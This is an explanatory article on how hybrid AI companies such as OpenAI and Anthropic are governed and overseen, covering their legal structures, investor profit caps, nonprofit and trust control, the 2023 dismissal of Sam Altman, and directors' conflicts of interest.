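# Independent oversight of generative AI companies with hybrid corporate structures

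## What hybrid AI companies are and what makes them hard to oversee

A hybrid company takes money from private investors, but a separate body or a special legal duty ties part of its control or profits to a public mission. Two of the largest developers of generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) have this form. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. An independent trust elects most of the board of Anthropic, which makes Claude. A person who uses either product might want to know who could stop the company if it acted against the public, and how they would find out.

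The mission is the public purpose in a company's or nonprofit's founding legal documents. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. The people pursuing it also face commercial pressure. In December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that revenue would be the company's most important business metric, but also urged them to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. Managers responsible for revenue are badly placed to judge alone when a pressure gets in the way of the mission.

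### The legal forms

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders provide capital and elect a board of directors, which hires and can fire the chief executive. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully, to the corporation and its shareholders. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) observe that where safety and profit conflict, the norm in US corporate law, above all in Delaware, favours returns to shareholders. They also grant that the norm is looser than it sounds. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors who decide honestly and on good information, so a board that delays a product for safety is unlikely to be held liable. It faces more pressure from shareholders, who can vote directors out or sell their shares.

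A nonprofit has no owners. It can charge for its work, pay salaries and run a surplus, but it must spend that surplus on its purpose rather than distribute it to private individuals. Its directors owe their fiduciary duty to that purpose. Because a nonprofit cannot sell shares, it struggles to raise the money AI development requires. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and hoped to fund its research through donations, but did not receive enough. Nonprofits are also hard to hold accountable, because their boards usually choose their own successors and there are no shareholders to vote directors out or sue. In the United States, each state's attorney general, its chief law officer, is responsible for supervising charities and their assets.

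A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. It can sell shares like any other company. In practice, this duty does more to protect directors who want to put the public first than to make other directors do so. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim points out that the board decides how to weigh these interests and which benefits and harms to report (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). McDonnell and Rozenshtein are more critical, arguing that a company can use the public benefit as a pretext while it pursues profit, and that little in the legal form will restrain it.

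The history of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives their view some support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI developers on safety, reports that xAI registered in Nevada as a standard for-profit in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, the following month. It gave up that status in May 2024, but a year later the public had not yet learned of the change and xAI was still describing itself to a court as a benefit corporation.

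A capped-profit company limits how much investors can take out. If the cap is ten times, someone who puts in $1 million can receive at most $10 million, and anything above that goes to a nonprofit. No statute creates this form, so it rests on the company's agreements with its investors. OpenAI used it from 2019 until October 2025, when it restructured as a public benefit corporation.

A foundation or trust can control a company through voting rights without taking profits from investors. The company creates a special class of shares whose holder can choose directors, and gives it to a body with a public purpose, which needs little or no financial stake. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), for instance, elects a majority of the board through one share that carries no claim on profits. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the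 for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, whatever its stake. Ebrahim treats the 26% stake that the Foundation received in 2025 as a surrender of nearly three-quarters of its control, but that figure measures its share of the company's value, not its power to appoint directors.

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs) with a mission-bound body above them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, who wrote before OpenAI's restructuring, thought foundation or trust control more promising than a PBC alone because it determines who picks the people in charge. They also recognized that a board insulated from investors can resist their pressure but can also drift from its mission through incompetence or self-dealing.

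### Who owns the companies and who elects their boards

Of five large AI developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a body of this kind or a public mission in law.

| Company | Legal form | Owners | Who elects the board | Public mission in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit foundation | OpenAI Foundation (26% in October 2025), Microsoft (24% in September 2026), staff and other investors | OpenAI Foundation | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |
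| Anthropic | PBC, on the stock market since November 2026 | Public and earlier investors, founders, business partners | LTBT elects the majority; stockholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of votes in the founders' hands | Develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit |
| xAI | Ordinary for-profit, part of SpaceX | SpaceX's shareholders | SpaceX's shareholders, with power concentrated in Elon Musk | None since May 2024 |
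| Google DeepMind | Ordinary for-profit, part of Google | Shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent | Alphabet's shareholders, with extra votes for founders' shares | None |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit | Meta's shareholders | Meta's shareholders, with extra votes for Mark Zuckerberg's shares | None |

When OpenAI's restructuring closed, Microsoft owned roughly 27% of the company, and current and former staff and other investors together owned 47%. Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). In November OpenAI raised another $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, so the other stakes have probably changed too.

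Anthropic's public investors control neither its board nor its shareholder votes. The trust picks most directors. For the remaining seats, and for shareholder votes in general, Founder LLC casts 50.1% of the votes through a single share, and each of the seven co-founders has one vote on how to use it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that this leaves 49.9% for everyone who holds ordinary Class A shares. The founders also held about 1.7 billion of those shares between them at the end of September 2026, counting some stock options.

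The trust is meant to bring independent people onto Anthropic's board, but its power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on its nominating committee.

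Founder control is common in this industry and does not make a company a hybrid. Founders' shares at Alphabet and Meta carry ten votes each. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Anthropic's arrangement, which spreads power among seven people, with SpaceX's stock-market listing, which concentrated it in Musk. Hybrids are unusual because they have a foundation or trust that must serve a mission. That mission does not bind other companies, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that caution at OpenAI or Anthropic does little for public safety if competitors without such a structure continue at full speed.

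### Why a generative model is hard to inspect

An AI model has no equivalent of the loan book that a bank's overseer can read. It consists of a very large file of numbers, often many billions of them, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn a user's text into a reply. Training sets the numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the replies improve. No engineer writes a line that makes the model refuse one request or flatter one kind of user, so reading the program shows how the model calculates but very little about how it will behave. Researchers can trace some of what goes on among the numbers, but nobody can yet predict a model's behavior by examining them.

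Watching a model's replies helps, but only to a point. A message of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10,000 to the power of 100 forms, which is a 1 followed by 400 zeros. Most of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test. The same message can also draw different replies on different tries. The company can add instructions that users never see, filter replies, or swap in a new version overnight. It also holds records of real conversations and its own test results, which an outsider with an ordinary account doesn't have. That outsider may also be testing a model that will be gone next month.

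The other difficulty is how many people use these companies' products. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to a table in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they may be too high. OpenAI acknowledged in a study that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026).

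Anthropic's reach is harder to judge. When it went public, it disclosed about 40 million customers without separating consumers from businesses, yet its latest quarterly revenue was $17 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. One customer can be a software firm that builds Claude into a product with millions of users, so probably far more than 40 million people depend on the model.

Opacity and reach together make oversight harder than either does alone. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million, a tester who runs 10,000 realistic conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it even once, and would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance. But if each of 1.2 billion weekly users holds one conversation a week, the same fault occurs about 1,200 times a week, or 600 if double counting has doubled the user figure. A fault too rare for a careful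 test to catch can therefore be common in use, and the company is best placed to notice it because it holds the conversation records.

Regulation can be ex ante or ex post. Ex ante regulation sets rules that a company must meet before or while it acts, such as a duty to test a model and report the results before release. Ex post regulation is enforcement after conduct or harm, through investigations, fines and lawsuits. Car makers face both, with crash tests before sale and liability when the brakes fail. For a generative model, the arithmetic above limits what tests before release can show. Enforcement afterwards can draw on real events, but by then the same model has been answering all its users, and a victim may need records that only the company has. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that regulators know less than the companies they regulate, a gap that may be wider in AI than elsewhere.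 That is partly why they take internal governance seriously, and also why they fear it will lull governments into doing less.

### Five questions for any overseer

Independent oversight means scrutiny by people whom the company does not choose, pay or dismiss at will, and who have the information and power to act. Whether a trustee, regulator or court meets this definition depends on who appoints it, what information it can see, what it can decide, who pays for it and who can remove it.

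An oversight body can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Anthropic's trust chooses most of the company's directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds nothing in the company's prospectus that lets the trust dismiss the chief executive directly. The OpenAI Foundation has the sole right to appoint OpenAI's directors, but others can also fire them, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that fought OpenAI's original restructuring plan. The Foundation also held shares and rights to shares in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, based on figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so a decision that lowers the company's value also lowers the value of the Foundation's holdings.

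Company auditors are a familiar example of oversight outside AI. In the United States, every company on the stock market must have an outside accounting firm examine its yearly accounts. A committee of the company's independent directors appoints the firm. The auditors can demand ledgers, question staff and confirm balances with the company's banks, though they check samples and can miss a good forgery. They cannot correct the accounts or halt the business, but they can refuse to endorse the figures, which alarms investors and lenders. The company pays the auditor, and the directors' committee can replace it. The company must then report the change to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, within four business days, and the outgoing firm must state whether it agrees with the company's explanation.

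An auditor therefore sees a great deal but is not fully independent, because the company chooses and pays it. This can matter a lot, as it did at the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work such as consulting, and the auditor endorsed accounts that hid large debts. Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded in 2002 by transferring the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors, barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and creating a separate board to inspect audit firms. The law left companies paying for their own audits.

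## Caps on investor returns

Investors and staff can earn far more from a successful AI company than an auditor earns in fees. In 2019, OpenAI tried to limit this financial incentive by capping what anyone could earn from its new for-profit arm, OpenAI LP. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave its nonprofit ordinary shares.

### How the 2019 cap worked

OpenAI (2019) capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor and expected the multiples to fall as it made progress. In 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

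OpenAI capped investor returns partly because it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to create far more value than it owed its investors and staff, and it wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. In 2020 Altman said such wealth was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have", a remark quoted in Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter against the restructuring.

The cap was also meant to influence behavior. An investor who has reached it gains nothing from further growth, and so has less reason to push for a risky release. Staff received capped stakes too, which let OpenAI offer recruits something close to startup shares without promising unlimited wealth. Alongside the cap, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote on payouts to investors and staff. Brockman testified in 2026, after the cap was removed,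 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

### A worked example

The figures here are invented to show how a cap works and are not OpenAI's terms. Let V be the total value the company eventually pays out, and let K be the most that investors, including staff, can receive between them, here $1 trillion. Investors hold 74%, so they receive the smaller of 0.74V and K, and the nonprofit receives the rest.

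The cap matters only when 0.74V exceeds K, which happens when V is above about $1.35 trillion. Below that point, the nonprofit gets 26%, as it would with an ordinary 26% stake.

| Total paid out (V) | Investors, with cap | Nonprofit, with cap | Nonprofit, plain 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0.37 trillion | $0.13 trillion | $0.13 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
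| $5 trillion | $1 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

A cap that rarely applies can still be worth a great deal to the nonprofit. Suppose V has a 90% chance of being $0.5 trillion and a 10% chance of being $5 trillion. The cap then makes no difference nine times out of ten, but it raises the nonprofit's average payout from about $0.25 trillion to about $0.52 trillion. This is why it matters whether most of OpenAI's value lies in the extreme upside, as the essay *The Mask Comes Off* claims.

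### The real payout terms

OpenAI's actual terms became public in 2026 through a lawsuit in which co-founder Elon Musk accuses the company of betraying its charitable mission. Under the 2023 agreement, each holder had a "target redemption amount", the most it could collect, with any excess going to the nonprofit. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that these amounts totaled $275 billion. Microsoft's was $92 billion, about seven times its investment of $13 billion. The nonprofit had its own target of $6.08 billion, based on intellectual property valued at $60.8 million.

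The nonprofit's share below the cap was therefore about 2.2%, not the 26% in the example. If OpenAI had paid out $200 billion in those proportions, the nonprofit would have received about $4 billion. It would have received every dollar above $275 billion, so a payout of $500 billion would have brought it about $231 billion. The nonprofit was also likely to wait for its money, because Microsoft had a right to 75% of profits until it recouped its investment and 49% after that, as Siegler recounts.

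The cap could also rise, because from 2025 Microsoft's target would grow by 20% a year until OpenAI met it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that such increases for investors would come out of the nonprofit's excess. If the whole $275 billion grew at that rate and OpenAI paid nothing out, it would reach about $985 billion after seven increases, close to the K in the example. A cap like that looks more like a loan at 20% interest than a fixed limit on profit, and it rises faster than the value of any company growing by less than 20% a year.

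Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that Musk complained at the trial that with a "super high" cap OpenAI is "really a for-profit". That is a fair description of a limit of 100 times the investment, taken alone. But the combined limit was within reach when OpenAI abandoned it. The price put on the Foundation's 26% in October 2025 implies a company worth about $500 billion, well above the combined limit of $275 billion, or $330 billion after one increase. This comparison is rough, because a valuation is not cash and investors who joined after 2023 would have added claims of their own.

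### Does a cap change what investors want?

Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, makes two objections to caps on investor returns in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), a wider critique of mission-driven company structures.

He argues that a cap can restrain only investors who want the capped profit. Many of the biggest investors in AI are technology companies that want early access to new systems, customers for their own products or information about future partners. Others can earn money through contracts between the AI company and businesses connected to them. Microsoft partly fits this description. GeekWire reports that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in a 2022 email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial agreements also gave it rights to OpenAI's technology that caps on returns did not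 limit.

Yet investors behaved as though the cap could reduce their returns. Microsoft's president reported the $92 billion target to Microsoft's board, with the annual increase in a footnote. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made half of its $40 billion investment conditional on the restructuring and an end to the cap, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Few investors would bargain that hard over a limit they did not expect to reach. This also supports another of Weiss's points, that caps make it harder to raise money.

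His other objection is that caps make investors less willing to pay for safety. Owners usually support safety spending because it protects the value of their shares, for instance by preventing lawsuits or harsh regulation. Owners near a cap have little to gain from extra value later, so they are less willing to give up money now for it. Suppose the invented company would be worth $1.5 trillion if it released a model today and $3 trillion if it spent another year on testing. Uncapped investors would wait because their shares would double in value, while capped investors would collect $1 trillion either way and would rather have it sooner.

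In other cases, the cap favors caution. A careful plan might make the company worth $1.2 trillion for certain, while a reckless one has a 25% chance of making it worth $6 trillion and a 75% chance of destroying it. Uncapped investors expect $0.89 trillion from the careful plan and $1.11 trillion from the reckless one, so they do better by gambling. Capped investors expect $0.89 trillion from the careful plan and only $0.25 trillion from the reckless one, so they do better with the careful plan. Which case is more realistic depends on whether the main danger is an all-or-nothing race or ordinary neglect of the long term. OpenAI's founders feared the race. The cap's 20% annual increase gives investors less reason to be impatient, since waiting a year pays them more, but the extra money comes from the nonprofit.

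The best reply to Weiss is that a cap can be worth having even if it changes no investor's behavior, because the excess would still go to a charity. His objections weaken the case for the cap as a safety device but barely affect the case for using it to divide a windfall. That use depends on the cap surviving until there is a windfall, and OpenAI's did not. Altman was right when he told Congress in May 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped profits, but the parties to a contract can agree to change it.

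### What replaced the cap in 2025

All shareholders now own the same kind of ordinary stock, with no cap on how much its value can rise with the company's. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft's 27% stake about $135 billion. According to OpenAI, Microsoft would have held 32.5% without the dilution from recent funding rounds.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the Foundation gets more shares the higher the price is above that threshold. A tenfold rise requires growth of about 17% a year. Starting from $500 billion, it implies a company worth at least $5 trillion, so the warrant would only just begin to pay out in the last row of the table above. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" without specifying the number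 of shares.

Critics thought the price was too low. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he says the nonprofit previously held most of the profit interests.

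The 2023 terms allow a rough check, again assuming that the whole $275 billion grew by 20% a year from 2025. On the 2026 figure, a 26% stake is worth more than the old entitlement only if OpenAI pays out less than about $520 billion in total. By 2031 the break-even point would be about $1.3 trillion. Claims from later investors would raise both thresholds, and the warrant would add something at the highest values. The Foundation therefore gave up much of the gain from extreme success for a better share of moderate success. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, the old terms look better for the Foundation on paper, though part of that value depends on money that investors might not have supplied with the cap in place.

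The new deal has the advantage of giving the nonprofit access to money sooner. Under the cap, it had to wait for others to collect. Its shares give it what Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, calls "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Even the campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) count the chance to spend sooner as a benefit.

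### The Foundation's wealth and its grants

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Of the $167 billion it held at the end of the year, $140.2 billion was OpenAI stock and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares, according to the tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That year it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, or roughly 2.5 cents for every $100 it held at the end of December, though it had owned the stock for only two months by then.

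The nonprofit's earlier record was also thin. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* reports that its spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year the for-profit arm took over most of the staff. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that this included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for Berkeley research on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

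The Foundation's giving has grown sharply since. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks, but set no deadline. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within a year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

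A billion dollars is about 0.6% of $167 billion. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, which here would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so the rule does not apply. Most of its wealth is also stock in a company that is not yet publicly traded, which makes it harder to sell. Not For Private Gain still finds the pace strange for an organization whose leaders expect AGI soon. It also warns that the Foundation may pay for things the company would otherwise fund itself. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their for-profit businesses.

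### Anthropic's giving pledges

Anthropic does not cap investor returns, but Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that all its co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company had committed to matching the staff's donations. The founders hold about 1.7 billion shares, 80% of which is nearly 1.4 billion.

These promises differ in legal force. In the United States, announcing an intention to give money away usually creates no enforceable debt. Courts in some states will enforce a pledge to a particular charity, especially one that has made plans in reliance on it, but Amodei's announcement named no charity that could sue. The founders' 80% pledge is therefore probably only a moral obligation, unless they have also signed agreements with recipients. Staff cannot take back shares they have already transferred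 to a charity. The company's promise to match those gifts is probably a binding contract with staff who have met its conditions, though that depends on the wording of the offer.

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its stock, and state attorneys general can intervene if it misuses charitable assets, but no public official is responsible for checking whether Anthropic's founders keep their promises.

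## Control by a nonprofit foundation

The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which nobody else holds. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they are mostly non-voting and issued to business partners.) Catherine Bracy and Orson Aguilar, who campaign against the restructuring, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the company's board.

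### What Class N stock allows

OpenAI accepted the main terms in an October 2025 agreement with California, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Paragraph 2 gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint directors of OpenAI Group PBC, as well as the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) reports that stockholders can also remove directors, but that the company's certificate of incorporation requires a two-thirds vote and lets them remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

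The Foundation's ordinary shares help it resist a stockholder vote to remove a director. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, the other stockholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes to remove the director. If the Foundation's stake fell to 10%, they would need about 74%. Even if a removal succeeded, the Foundation would fill the empty seat, so stockholders could not choose the successor.

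Under paragraph 7, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it takes any of six actions.

| Action that needs approval | What the approval protects |
|---|---|
| Amending the corporate governance guidelines | The board's own working rules |
| Amending the article that states the company's mission | The mission |
| Selling or merging the company, or selling material assets | Control over who owns the business |
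| Issuing more Class N shares | The Foundation's position as the only holder |
| Creating other shares that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares | The sole right to appoint |
| Changing the certificate or bylaws in a way that does particular harm to the Class N holder | The Class N rights themselves |

These approvals protect the structure but give the Foundation no say over prices, products, lobbying or contracts with a director's other businesses. On those matters it can only replace the directors, and their successors may make the same decisions. Safety is the exception, because a committee of the Foundation's board can stop a release.

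OpenAI's nonprofit had more control before 2025. It controlled the management of the for-profit arm, and the operating agreement that investors and staff accepted put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit" (quoted in Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). The company's directors must now consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, but they may weigh it against stockholders' interests in all others. OpenAI had also promised to reserve artificial general intelligence for the nonprofit to govern, which left open the possibility of never selling it. *Not For Private Gain* calls the end of that promise "a poignant loss".

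### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power once, when it dismissed Sam Altman as CEO, and the dismissal lasted less than five days. Three of the board's six members were co-founders: Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work for OpenAI. Sutskever and these three lost confidence in Altman, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure*. Sutskever had compiled seventy pages of Slack messages as evidence against Altman and Brockman, and had sent them as disappearing messages because he feared Altman, according to New Yorker reporting recounted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026).

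On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company but had no power to prevent the firing (Confino, 2023). Investors had no seat on the board, and one told Fortune (2023) that nobody had informed them beforehand.

Altman spent the weekend campaigning to be reinstated. Bloomberg Law reported that Microsoft offered him a job almost immediately and was willing to hire his colleagues too. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to bring him back. Of the four directors who had turned against Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Altman rejoined the board the following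 March.

### Why the legal power was not enough

The dismissal was within the directors' rights, and they reversed it because they were about to lose nearly the whole staff, not because a court or investor overruled them.

Money is part of the explanation. Employees held stakes in the for-profit arm, and OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. A collapse would have wiped out most of that value. But money cannot explain everyone's choice. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had complained to the board about Altman's management, yet she was the first to sign the letter calling for his return, and Sutskever signed it too. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026) takes this account from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with about 260 people. Both Murati and Sutskever had doubts about Altman but preferred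 his return to the company's collapse.

OpenAI also depended on Microsoft, which supplied the computers that trained and ran its models, had rights to its technology and was ready to hire its staff. Directors can sometimes win such a standoff by letting people leave, but OpenAI's staff could have continued the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them. The board would have kept legal control of a company with little left in it, without advancing the nonprofit's mission.

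The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. Fortune (2023) reported that the public had heard only of a "breakdown in communications", and many people guessed that the dispute was about safety. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, a later independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. The board had seventy pages of evidence that might have persuaded some employees, but it never showed it to them. Witnesses at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit blamed bad legal advice for how the board handled the dismissal, but experts interviewed by Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

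In October 2025 OpenAI made it harder to fire the chief executive by adopting bylaws that require the agreement of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit board was enough. David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, drew attention to the change, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). If the company's board consists of Altman and eight other people who also sit on the Foundation's board, six of those eight must vote to fire him, so three can block his dismissal. The 2023 vote would have met the new requirement, because all three non-employee directors supported it. The Foundation could also replace the directors who oppose a dismissal, but most of the people voting on that would be members of the company's board themselves.

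OpenAI relies less on Microsoft for computing than it did. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business in 2025, though Transformer reports that OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI has agreed to buy around $750 billion of computing from its suppliers by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). A board that caused a crisis would therefore hear from other companies as well as Microsoft.

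Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must now be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and could use those meetings to explain a dismissal without publishing their reasons. The agreement does not require the directors to explain a dismissal to staff or the public.

### Nearly the same people on both boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, because the California agreement keeps the committee's chair off the company's board. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to "avoid fragmented governance".

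Paragraph 14 gave the Foundation one year to have a second director who serves only on its board. Delaware's attorney general also set a minimum of two such directors, including Kolter (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In July 2026 OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards, which left Kolter as the only one of the Foundation's ten directors who served on its board alone. On September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners, two of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve only on its board.

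In 2025 OpenAI said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggests that someone would give up a seat on the company's board, but nobody did. The California agreement refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which could mean someone who was already a director in 2025 or anyone who is a director at the deadline. The *Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but only just.

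Christiano has been willing to criticize the company. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices. But winning a vote on the eleven-member board takes six votes, so he and Kolter would need the support of four of the nine dual directors.

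The overlap would matter less if the two boards had the same duties. In 2023 only one board mattered, and its members served the mission. Today nine people owe one set of duties to the Foundation and another to the company. If OpenAI wanted to merge with a rival, the nine would first act as company directors, weighing the price for stockholders along with the mission. They would then review their own decision as the Foundation's board, approving or rejecting the merger based on the mission alone. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the final settlement is stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but says of the overlapping directors that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

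The one real advantage of overlap is that Foundation directors who sit on the company's board see its plans early and in detail, while a separate foundation might learn only what managers chose to report. But the Foundation can get this information without sharing directors, because Kolter and Christiano attend the company's board meetings as nonvoting observers.

The agreement's main remedy is mandatory yearly training for directors who sit on both boards, covering their duties to each. The company's own chief compliance officer runs the session with outside lawyers. It may help directors who are confused about which duty applies, but it is unlikely to change the vote of a director who has spent the year working toward a higher valuation.

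Not For Private Gain observes that if the directors' real loyalty is to the company, Class N stock would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI considered special voting rights in February 2025 to fend off a hostile bid from Musk. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants the nonprofit dissolved, similarly complained that the 2025 plan would free the company from the basic accountability that listed companies owe their shareholders.

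### Directors' outside business interests

Musk's lawsuit also brought out how much business OpenAI does with companies in which its leaders have a personal stake. The *Report Card* lists the main cases:

- Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip maker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California agreement.
- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company that has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI.
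- Taylor, the chair, runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners.

Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. He reportedly took no shares in OpenAI in the 2025 restructuring, so much of any gain he makes from its growth may come through its suppliers and partners.

The *Report Card* calls this a pattern of self-dealing. A director's stake in a supplier is a reason to check a contract, but it does not prove that OpenAI paid too much or chose badly. Delaware law allows such deals and generally protects them from challenge if directors with no stake in them approve in good faith, knowing the relevant facts, or if the terms are fair to the company. The important facts about the Cerebras contract are who approved it and what they knew.

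OpenAI lists every Foundation director as of 2025 except Altman as independent, including Taylor and D'Angelo. Paragraph 15 of the agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no interest "that could compromise their judgment". The company's board decides who meets that test. Not For Private Gain objected to this arrangement in 2025 because it thought some directors' outside ties could bias them, and it asked the attorneys general to check the board's decisions.

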